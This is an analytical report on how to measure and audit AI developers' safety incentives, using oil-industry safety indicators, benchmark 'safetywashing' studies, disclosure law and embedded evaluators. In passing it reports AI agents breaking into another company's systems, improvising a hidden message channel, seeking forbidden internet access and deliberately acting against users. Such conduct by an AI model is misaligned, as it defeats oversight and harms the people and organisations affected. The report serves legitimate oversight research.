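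The analyst should look closely at some rows before classifying them. If 38 of 40 overdue fixes concern the wording of error messages, the total is weak evidence about catastrophic risk. The analyst should also check whose work the figures cover. On BP's 2009 scorecard for the Gulf of Mexico, the index of process safety incidents had a number for BP but none for its contractors, although contractors do most of the front-line work on a deepwater rig. An AI developer's figures might similarly omit the outside firms that run its tests.

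### Adapting the four tiers of the refinery standard

The oil industry has a system for ranking such measures. After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's US trade body, write a standard for process safety indicators with the United Steelworkers union. API acknowledges in a presentation that some companies had until then judged their process safety by their occupational safety figures. The resulting standard, *Recommended Practice 754*, first came out in April 2010, the month of the Macondo blowout, but it covered refineries and petrochemical plants, not rigs.

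The standard sorts indicators into four tiers. The right-hand column is a proposed version for AI.

| Tier | At a refinery | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release of dangerous material with the gravest results, such as a death or a large fire | A loss of control over a model, or misuse of one, that causes deaths or very large damage |
| 2 | A release with lesser results | A model breaks into another organisation's systems but does limited harm |
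| 3 | A safety system has to act, for example by shutting down a unit | A monitor halts a run, responders take a compromised service offline, or a manager waives a release gate |
| 4 | The condition of safeguards and management systems, such as inspections and training | Overdue fixes, monitored share of internal use, response times, near misses investigated |

The break-in at Hugging Face would probably fall in Tier 2, and OpenAI's shutdown of a compromised service at most eight days earlier in Tier 3. A figure that affects someone's bonus needs a more certain classification. Keim testified for API that companies can compare themselves on an indicator only if its definition is precise. A refinery can weigh what it spilled, and AI developers would need equally simple thresholds. One model comes from an offshore drilling group, which puts an event in its top category if, for example, someone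 dies, five people are injured, the crew loses control of the well or the direct damage exceeds $1 million.

API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for public reporting and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for use inside individual plants. It makes sense to keep this division for AI, because published Tier 3 counts can make a developer that monitors more carefully look worse. Suppose two developers use their models equally heavily. One monitors 90 per cent of internal use and records 36 Tier 3 events, while the other monitors 10 per cent and records eight. If events are equally common in unmonitored use, the first developer had about 40 events and the second about 80. An investigator should still ask for the raw counts, along with the share of use that was monitored.

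The tiers are based on the assumption that small incidents come before large ones. *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, a guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, says a rise in low-consequence events might therefore warn of something worse. That is plausible only if the small and large events share causes. Back sprains, for example, are minor and frequent but don't predict explosions. A rise in rude answers probably reveals little about whether a model will escape, but a rise in agents finding forbidden internet access might be a warning. A new model could also do something on its first attempt that its predecessors couldn't, so a record of few lower-tier incidents is less reassuring just after a jump in capability.

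### What supports each catastrophic-risk measure

The evidence for the five measures comes mainly from the oil industry, with some support from OpenAI's incidents in 2026. It is enough to make the measures reasonable to ask for, but not to establish that a company with better figures will have fewer disasters.

Overdue fixes have the most support as a safety metric, because managers at Texas City closed fewer of them after BP stopped paying them to do so. But BP's Gulf scorecard for 2009 showed no overdue actions from safety audits and 100 per cent completion of actions from incident investigations, and the Macondo well blew out the following April. A perfect figure can mean that the auditors asked for too little, so the analyst should read the ten most serious fixes whatever the total is.

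OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the July break-in, which supports measuring how much internal use a company monitors. A simple percentage could still mislead. A company that monitors 98 per cent of its internal use would be poorly protected if the other 2 per cent consisted of hacking tests.

The Chemical Safety Board gives the response time to well kicks as an example of a process safety indicator, and the time an AI developer takes to act on a warning is a close equivalent. A company should report its slowest response as well as the median, because the slowest response is the one that matters here and the median can hide it. If nine responses take ten minutes and one takes eight days, the median is ten minutes.

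The nearest precedent for counting waived gates is a draft from a British forum of well operators, which proposed counting each permission to depart from a technical standard and each operation that went ahead with critical audit items outstanding. The proposal isn't evidence that these counts predict accidents. Zero waivers is also ambiguous, since a company can rewrite a gate instead of waiving it. Steven Newman, Transocean's president, had a good way to question a reported zero. In an email complaining about his company's indicators, he imagined asking rig managers how many tasks had started without a planning discussion. He expected them to answer zero, and asking "how do you KNOW that?" would be the useful part.

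Investigating near misses would have helped at OpenAI, where staff saw the models' improvised message channel in May and June. But that is one case, chosen because it ended badly. The share of near misses a company investigates is also less informative than what it changes afterwards.

### Safety as a selling point

Customers, like boards, can reward safety. Anthropic is the natural company to examine because safety is central to its brand, according to Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*.

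Anthropic says on the cover of its stock-market filing that its status as a public benefit corporation is consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the company's own technology. Mowshowitz finds the warning muted. He thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company. The delay to its next model a month later fits this reading, since it was a sacrifice that Anthropic had not advertised to investors.

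Rolfes describes rogue AI as an operational risk that grows as agents get more autonomy and more access to real systems. He says it could expose Anthropic to legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and damaged trust among business customers. These are real reasons for caution, but, like a fall in the share price, they leave out the harm to everyone else.

Customers can more easily reward safety they can see. A bank that buys an agent can check whether it leaks account data, invents figures or deletes files, and can switch to a rival developer if it does. The bank can't easily check how Anthropic contains its internal tests, and it has little reason to pay extra for better containment because the protection covers everyone, including the bank's competitors.

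Some of the benefit of visible safety carries over to catastrophic risk. A customer that insists on secure, well-monitored agents is paying for safeguards that could also limit a catastrophe, and a company with a reputation for safety has more to lose from a scandal. An analyst could estimate how much carries over by reading customers' security questionnaires, the sales team's presentations and the recorded reasons for lost contracts. The filing isn't enough to settle the question because Anthropic wrote it for investors. If no customer has ever asked how internal tests are contained, the sales figures give executives little reason to improve that containment.

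### Safety scores that rise with capability

A company's scores on public safety benchmarks can improve without any work on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word to mean presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety, and measured how easily this could happen.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put every test on a common scale. They then calculated the single weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation and gave each model a capability score:

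Capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here *z* is the model's standardised score on a test and *w* is the test's weight. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 100 per cent means the same order and −100 per cent means the reverse.

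| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
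| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. A developer that reports ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores can expect both to improve whenever it trains a larger model, even though the larger model is also likely to know more about biological weapons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI's GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2, which could not have helped anyone design a weapon.

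A safety metric's formula can matter as much as its subject. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy. Another measure, which leaves out the part of the Brier score that rewards being right, had a 20.1 per cent correlation.

An improvement can still have value when the correlation is high. Users are better off with a model that gives fewer false answers, however the developer achieved it. But it is a mistake to treat the score as evidence of extra effort on safety or of lower overall risk.

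Later work supports the warning but also complicates it. Desai and colleagues set aside eight of their benchmarks as unreliable or too easy and compared the remaining 48. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models differently. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability, positively or negatively, than with one another. The researchers caution that weak agreement may only mean that a word like "bias" covers several different things.

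One example is a bias benchmark called BBQ. A model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym, then have to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark developers report when they release a model.

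*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that different agent benchmarks can rank the same model at opposite ends. Of 18 models, the small Llama-3.1-8B was safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but worst on R-Judge at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. An agent can do well on AgentHarm by refusing the task or by being too weak to finish it.

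Wang and colleagues also nearly drew a false conclusion from a small sample. Across seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly on R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64), but across 18 models there was almost no correlation (+0.02). An analyst who compares a company's last five models could easily be misled in the same way. Testing one model with and without a particular safeguard is more reliable, because a general rise in capability is then unlikely to explain the difference.

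### How measures fail once they are rewarded

Rewarding a measure with money or praise gives people a reason to improve the number by any means available. Leaving catastrophic-risk measures unrewarded would avoid this problem, but managers would probably neglect them, as they seem to have done at Texas City. The analyst should therefore examine how each rewarded figure could become misleading and what the company does about it.

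Under-reporting is the simplest way a safety metric can fail. Transocean required everyone on its rigs to hand in a card each day describing something safe or unsafe they had seen, and it listed these observations among its leading indicators. Crew members told the Chemical Safety Board that they feared discipline, and some said they had seen people fired over a card. The daily quota also produced pointless cards, which made serious concerns harder to spot. Safety meetings focused on the number of cards rather than their content. An AI developer would get similar results by rewarding teams for having few incidents or for filing many reports.

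A company can stage harmless warning signs to estimate how many real ones its staff don't report. Suppose it stages 20 and staff report 12 of them, or 60 per cent. If they also reported 30 real signs, there were probably about 50 real ones in all. The estimate is too low if the staged signs were easier to spot than real ones, or if people are more willing to report things that can't get a colleague into trouble.

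Narrow tests are harder to notice because their results can be accurate. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 34 of 40 benchmarks run in a sandbox, an isolated imitation of the real environment, and that few weight failures by severity. Without weights, a model that gives ten rude answers in 1,000 tests scores worse than one that fails five times, even if one of the five failures is a working recipe for nerve gas. The company should set the weights before it sees the results. In several benchmarks, agents also recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway, so a company that tests only whether its models can recognise danger may learn little about how they will act.

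People can also aim a fix directly at the score. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches) with precision (the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right). About 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527:

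F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

A program that always answers "unsafe" beats five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored, even though each of those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The remedy is to report a second figure that gets worse when somebody cheats on the first. Here that figure is the share of safe records labeled correctly, on which the program would score zero. Similarly, a company should reward managers for reducing wrongly refused requests only if dangerous requests don't get through more often.

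The count of overdue fixes has no matching measure to compare it against, so someone has to check by hand that the fixes marked closed were actually made. If an inspector from outside the team picks 20 closed fixes at random and finds that four were never made, about a fifth of all the fixes reported closed were probably never made. With only 20 checked, the true share could be from about 6 to 44 per cent, but even 6 per cent would be a reason to hold back the bonus and check the rest.

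## Which factors can be assessed before a major failure

An inspector can check a sample of 20 closed fixes before anything has gone wrong. The bonus terms of the manager who closed them are harder to get, and outsiders may not see those terms until a court demands them. The table lists the five factors roughly from most to least public. An invited assessor is an outsider whom the company admits on agreed terms. An authority is a regulator, prosecutor or court that can demand records without the company's consent.

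| Factor | Who can see it now | How directly it bears on a safeguard | How easily a company can stage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive pay and shares | The public, for top executives of listed companies; for most other managers, only an authority | Indirectly, through several people's decisions | Holdings are hard to fake, but adding a small safety bonus is easy |
| Board | The public, for charters and biographies; an authority, for minutes and board papers | Indirectly, unless directors decide on releases | Easily, since a committee can meet and change nothing |
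| Revenue targets and deadlines | The public, for launch dates and total commitments; an invited assessor, for schedules; an authority, for targets blacked out of contracts | Directly, if a fixed date shortened a test | Fairly easily, by padding the first plan |
| Resources for safety | An invited assessor, if the company agrees | Directly, if managers refused a request for a safeguard | Percentages easily, usage logs with difficulty |
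| Safety metrics | An invited assessor, if the company agrees | Most directly, since overdue fixes and waived gates are facts about safeguards | Totals easily, random checks with difficulty |

The factors most visible to the public tend to be the least directly connected to safeguards. Anyone can look up how many shares Dario Amodei owned on 30 September, but not how many release gates Anthropic waived that month, if it waived any. A journalist working from public records will therefore write mostly about pay, and readers may conclude that pay matters most.

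### Why a general incentive is weak evidence

A finding helps identify a dangerous company only if it is more common among dangerous companies than among the rest. Equity pay (shares, options or share units) is common nearly everywhere in the industry.

The table uses invented figures for 1,000 imaginary developers, 5 per cent of which are heading for a major failure. Of the developers heading for failure, 90 per cent pay their executives mainly in equity, compared with 70 per cent of the others. An assessor would find both a waived release gate and overdue fixes at 60 per cent of the developers heading for failure and at 10 per cent of the others.

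| Finding | Among the 50 heading for failure | Among the other 950 | Chance of failure, given the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity-heavy pay | 45 | 665 | 45 ÷ 710 = 6% |
| Waived gate with overdue fixes | 30 | 95 | 30 ÷ 125 = 24% |

Finding equity-heavy pay raises the estimate only from 5 per cent to about 6. A waived gate raises it to about 24 per cent, because waived gates are six times as common among the developers in trouble as among the others. Finding both would raise it to about 29 per cent if the two findings were independent. The true figure would probably be lower if equity pay is part of the reason managers waive gates, because the findings would then overlap.

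Of the 125 developers with a waived gate, 95 are not heading for failure, so even this sign would be a false alarm about three times in four. That makes it a good reason to look more closely, but not a good reason to fine anyone.

Staging would weaken the evidence further. Suppose that, among developers heading for failure, half of those that waive gates learn to hide the waivers, for instance by rewriting the gate. The finding would then turn up at 30 per cent of the developers heading for failure and would raise the estimate only to about 14 per cent. A clean result would also be less reassuring, lowering the estimate from 5 per cent to 3.9 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent if nobody hid anything.

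### What companies have to disclose

Securities filings are the best public source on pay, but OpenAI is still private and doesn't have to publish them. Before its annual shareholder meeting, a listed American company publishes a proxy statement that covers top executives' pay and the board's role in overseeing risk. Executives and directors must also report most of their share trades within two business days, so an analyst can compare the trade dates with the company's release schedule.

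One disclosure rule that deals directly with incentives, Item 402(s) of Regulation S-K, requires companies to discuss their pay policies for all employees if those policies create risks that are reasonably likely to have a material adverse effect on the company. Companies make that judgement themselves, and many report in only a sentence or two that no such risk exists. The rule also concerns harm to the company, so it leaves out most of the harm an AI accident would do to other people.

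The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers more of the five factors. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Commitment 8 of that chapter has three measures on how a company manages "systemic risks", which include loss of control and help with mass-casualty weapons.

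- Measure 8.1 requires the company to assign responsibility for these risks at every level, from the board to the teams that do the work.
- Measure 8.2 requires its management bodies to oversee whether the people responsible get enough staff, money, information and compute.
- Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture. The suggested signs of one include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

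Measure 8.3 is unusual among AI safety rules in mentioning incentives, but its example concerns staff who assess and reduce risks, not the chief executive's shares. The signs it lists are only examples, so a company can sign the code without running a survey. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, including how they allocate responsibility, but they can limit what they publish to a summary.

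Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand the documents it needs to assess compliance, and it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It isn't clear whether a research director's bonus terms would count as necessary for that assessment, though the Commission could cite Measure 8.3 as a reason to request them.

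American state laws require developers to disclose more about their procedures than about their incentives. Most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their internal governance and how they review safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

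An analyst can compare a company's published framework with what the company did before a particular release. A breach would be a strong finding because the company wrote the rule. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is a weak incentive, since Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, but publicity about a breach might matter more.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Neither law requires a company to publish bonus terms, safety budgets or board papers.

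Employees can supply some of what these documents omit. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for safety reports and to send monthly updates to the person who made a report. The company must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, which creates a dated record of warnings that reached the board. In Europe, the AI Office has run its own anonymous channel since November 2025.

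Under US securities law, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A whistleblower would receive $2–6 million from a $20 million penalty, for example, which could make up for a fall in the value of their shares. The award depends on a breach of securities law, such as misleading investors about safeguards, so an employee who reports a danger that the company has described honestly gets nothing.

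Outside ratings combine public information of this kind into a grade. In the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, graded seven developers on 33 indicators, and none scored above C+. The index covers company structure and whistleblowing policies, but its graders can't inspect bonus contracts or release schedules.

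Part of the evidence comes from companies' answers to a questionnaire about themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says that outside testers received early versions of its model o3 as well as the final candidates. Three months earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that some testers had less than a week with o3. Both accounts could be true, but only the newspaper's helps an analyst judge whether a deadline shortened the testing.

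### What assessors inside the companies can see

Until recently, outside assessors often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does embedded evaluations, but the break-in supports it.

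In February and March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These incidents are the closest thing to a count of near misses across several companies, though some may have been trivial.

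In September Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. By mid-November, METR was working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four assessors. The table compares these five arrangements. It leaves out SecureBio and Accenture, which Anthropic also names as evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

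| Assessor | Subject | Closest it comes to the five factors |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices, and how much AI speeds up research | Data on training compute and headcount |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist their developer's control | Records of changes to training and of what monitors flagged |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of monitors | Monitoring records for that run |
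| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of internal alignment tests | What those tests cover |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Nothing obvious |

Pay, safety budgets and board papers do not appear in any of these five scopes. METR's remit at Anthropic includes safety practices and risk management, which may be broad enough for METR to request information about them.

#### METR at Anthropic

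The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms on which Anthropic gives independent researchers employee-level access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

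METR's first report under the new access examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing important evidence it had to leave out.

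An incentive analysis would probably face the same redactions. Anthropic gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish. An assessor who measured the share of compute going to safety might be able to publish a conclusion but not the figure.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the unredacted report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the redacted information could speed up other AI developers, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter of the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Byrne wrote that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead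 of public safety.

The refusal is consistent with that concern, but also with a sincere fear of speeding up the whole industry, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. A confidential copy would do little damage in either respect if the committee kept it secret, so Anthropic's answer to the second request will reveal more about those motives than its answer to the first.

#### Four assessors at OpenAI

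OpenAI's terms are tighter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to the company's description in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

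Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

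Access to employees is also limited. If someone who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet.

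These rules work for a study of models, because a transcript or an experiment can confirm what an engineer says. They would seriously hinder a study of incentives, where much of the evidence is what employees expect to happen if they delay a launch. At Texas City, employees told the Telos consultants that managers rewarded production and budget compliance first. Under Apollo's terms, BP could have declined to confirm this, and the consultants would have needed independent proof before publishing it.

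#### How independent an invited assessor can be

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. However, it is funded by donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy, and took no payment from Anthropic for the October assessment, although it used free tokens.

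Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer, because an assessor who works by invitation depends on the company to be invited back. Companies can also refuse to be assessed. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

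Anthropic compares METR's role to that of examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal authority, but they can still miss bad incentives. In a 2017 review of its own work, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, found that its examiners at Wells Fargo had known in early 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming sales incentives but had not followed them up properly. Employees kept opening accounts without customers' permission for years. An assessor therefore needs a duty to pursue such evidence as well as access to it.

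METR's proposals for investigating serious incidents also focus on the models. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to establish the "motives" behind an agent's misbehaviour and trace them to its training and deployment. The researchers would interview staff, and could also ask them about managers' motives.

### A staged assessment

An assessor already working inside a company could examine the five factors in stages, starting with the cheapest.

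1. Public record. The assessor collects filings, safety frameworks, launch dates and share terms, and lists the questions they leave open.
2. Document request. Every company gets the same short list, with the records closest to safeguards first: waived gates, overdue fixes, refused requests for safety compute, and the first and final schedules of two releases that the assessor chooses. The board papers on those releases come next. The bonus terms of whoever approved them come last, since they matter most if the decisions look odd.
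3. Confidential staff survey. An outside firm collects the answers and never gives the company anyone's individual response.
4. Interviews. The assessor chooses the people, including former employees and some current staff picked at random, and asks about particular decisions.
5. Findings. Each one comes with a date on which the assessor will check it again.

The Baker Panel provides a model for the survey. It questioned thousands of workers at BP's five US refineries and compared their answers by refinery and type of job. Similar comparisons would be useful at an AI developer. If 90 per cent of managers but only 40 per cent of testers agree that a tester can delay a launch, the assessor can ask about the difference in the interviews. The firm should not publish results for groups of fewer than about ten people, because colleagues could guess who said what.

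Asking employees about events works better than asking them about values. Almost anyone will agree that their employer cares about safety, but answering "Did you decide against raising a safety concern in the past year?" requires thinking of a particular occasion.

The assessor also has to consider who didn't answer. Suppose 120 of 200 safety staff respond, and 36 of them, or 30 per cent, expect punishment for delaying a launch. If none of the other 80 share that fear, the figure for all 200 is 18 per cent, and if all of them do, it is 58 per cent. A low response rate might be a sign of fear, or it might only mean that staff were busy.

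A finding should identify the record, the safeguard it affects and the company's explanation. For example, an assessor might report on 1 December that managers had waived three gates and left 12 fixes overdue, that the company blamed a shortage of engineers, and that it had promised to close ten of the fixes by 1 March. The assessor would inspect a random sample in March, and would list any records the company refused to provide as "not examined".

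### How the assessment could mislead

Companies that disclose the most can be penalized for it when they are assessed. MPs wrote to Anthropic about METR's report, which existed because Anthropic had given METR access. A developer that refused access to all outside assessors would have had no such report for MPs to question. If every disclosed weakness becomes a scandal, company lawyers will advise disclosing less.

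It would help to publish both how many of the requested records each company supplied and what those records showed. Suppose one developer supplies all ten requested records and four show problems, while another supplies only two and neither shows any. Counting only problems would rank the second developer higher, even though nobody outside the company has seen its other eight records.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A company can hold the committee meetings, run the survey and write the risk culture policy that the EU code describes without changing a single decision. An assessor can partly guard against this by choosing which fixes to inspect from the full list of closed ones, and by asking for an example of a decision that the new policy changed. If nobody can name one after a year, the policy has probably had no practical effect.

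A quiet period can also lead people to relax too early, as BP's executives did when injury rates improved. The assessor should set the next review date before seeing the results, so that a good year doesn't become a reason to cancel the review. The review should come sooner if the company trains a much more capable model.

### Whether it is too early to start

Sceptics can fairly object that nobody knows the true values of the percentages in the invented example. AI developers have not had enough major accidents to test whether waived gates tend to come before them. The oil industry had many disasters to learn from and still didn't publish its standard for process safety indicators until 2010. If lawmakers adopted a poor list of indicators now, companies might spend years improving the wrong figures.

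Assessors are also scarce. METR's October report took about 27 person-weeks and dealt mainly with one question. Assessors who review meeting minutes and bonus plans have less time to test whether a model deceives its developer.

The lack of accident data is a good argument against using the assessment to predict accidents or rank companies by risk, but a weaker one against using it to find faults. If a filter against biological weapons fails 15 per cent of the time, or a serious fix is six months overdue, the company should correct the problem even if it would never have caused a disaster.

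Waiting would also make the lack of data worse. Companies delete logs and revise schedules, and after an accident people remember their reasons differently. An investigator would then have detailed records from the company that had the accident and almost none from the others. Nobody could tell whether waived gates were unusual at that company or common at the others too. Collecting records now, before anyone knows which company will have an accident, would allow that comparison.

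Assessors are scarce, which is a reason to keep the first round small. Requesting lists of waived gates, overdue fixes and refused compute requests takes far less of an assessor's time than spending 11 weeks on site, and assessors can leave executive pay until a particular decision gives them reason to examine it. Developers could compile these lists themselves now, though an outsider would still have to check a sample.
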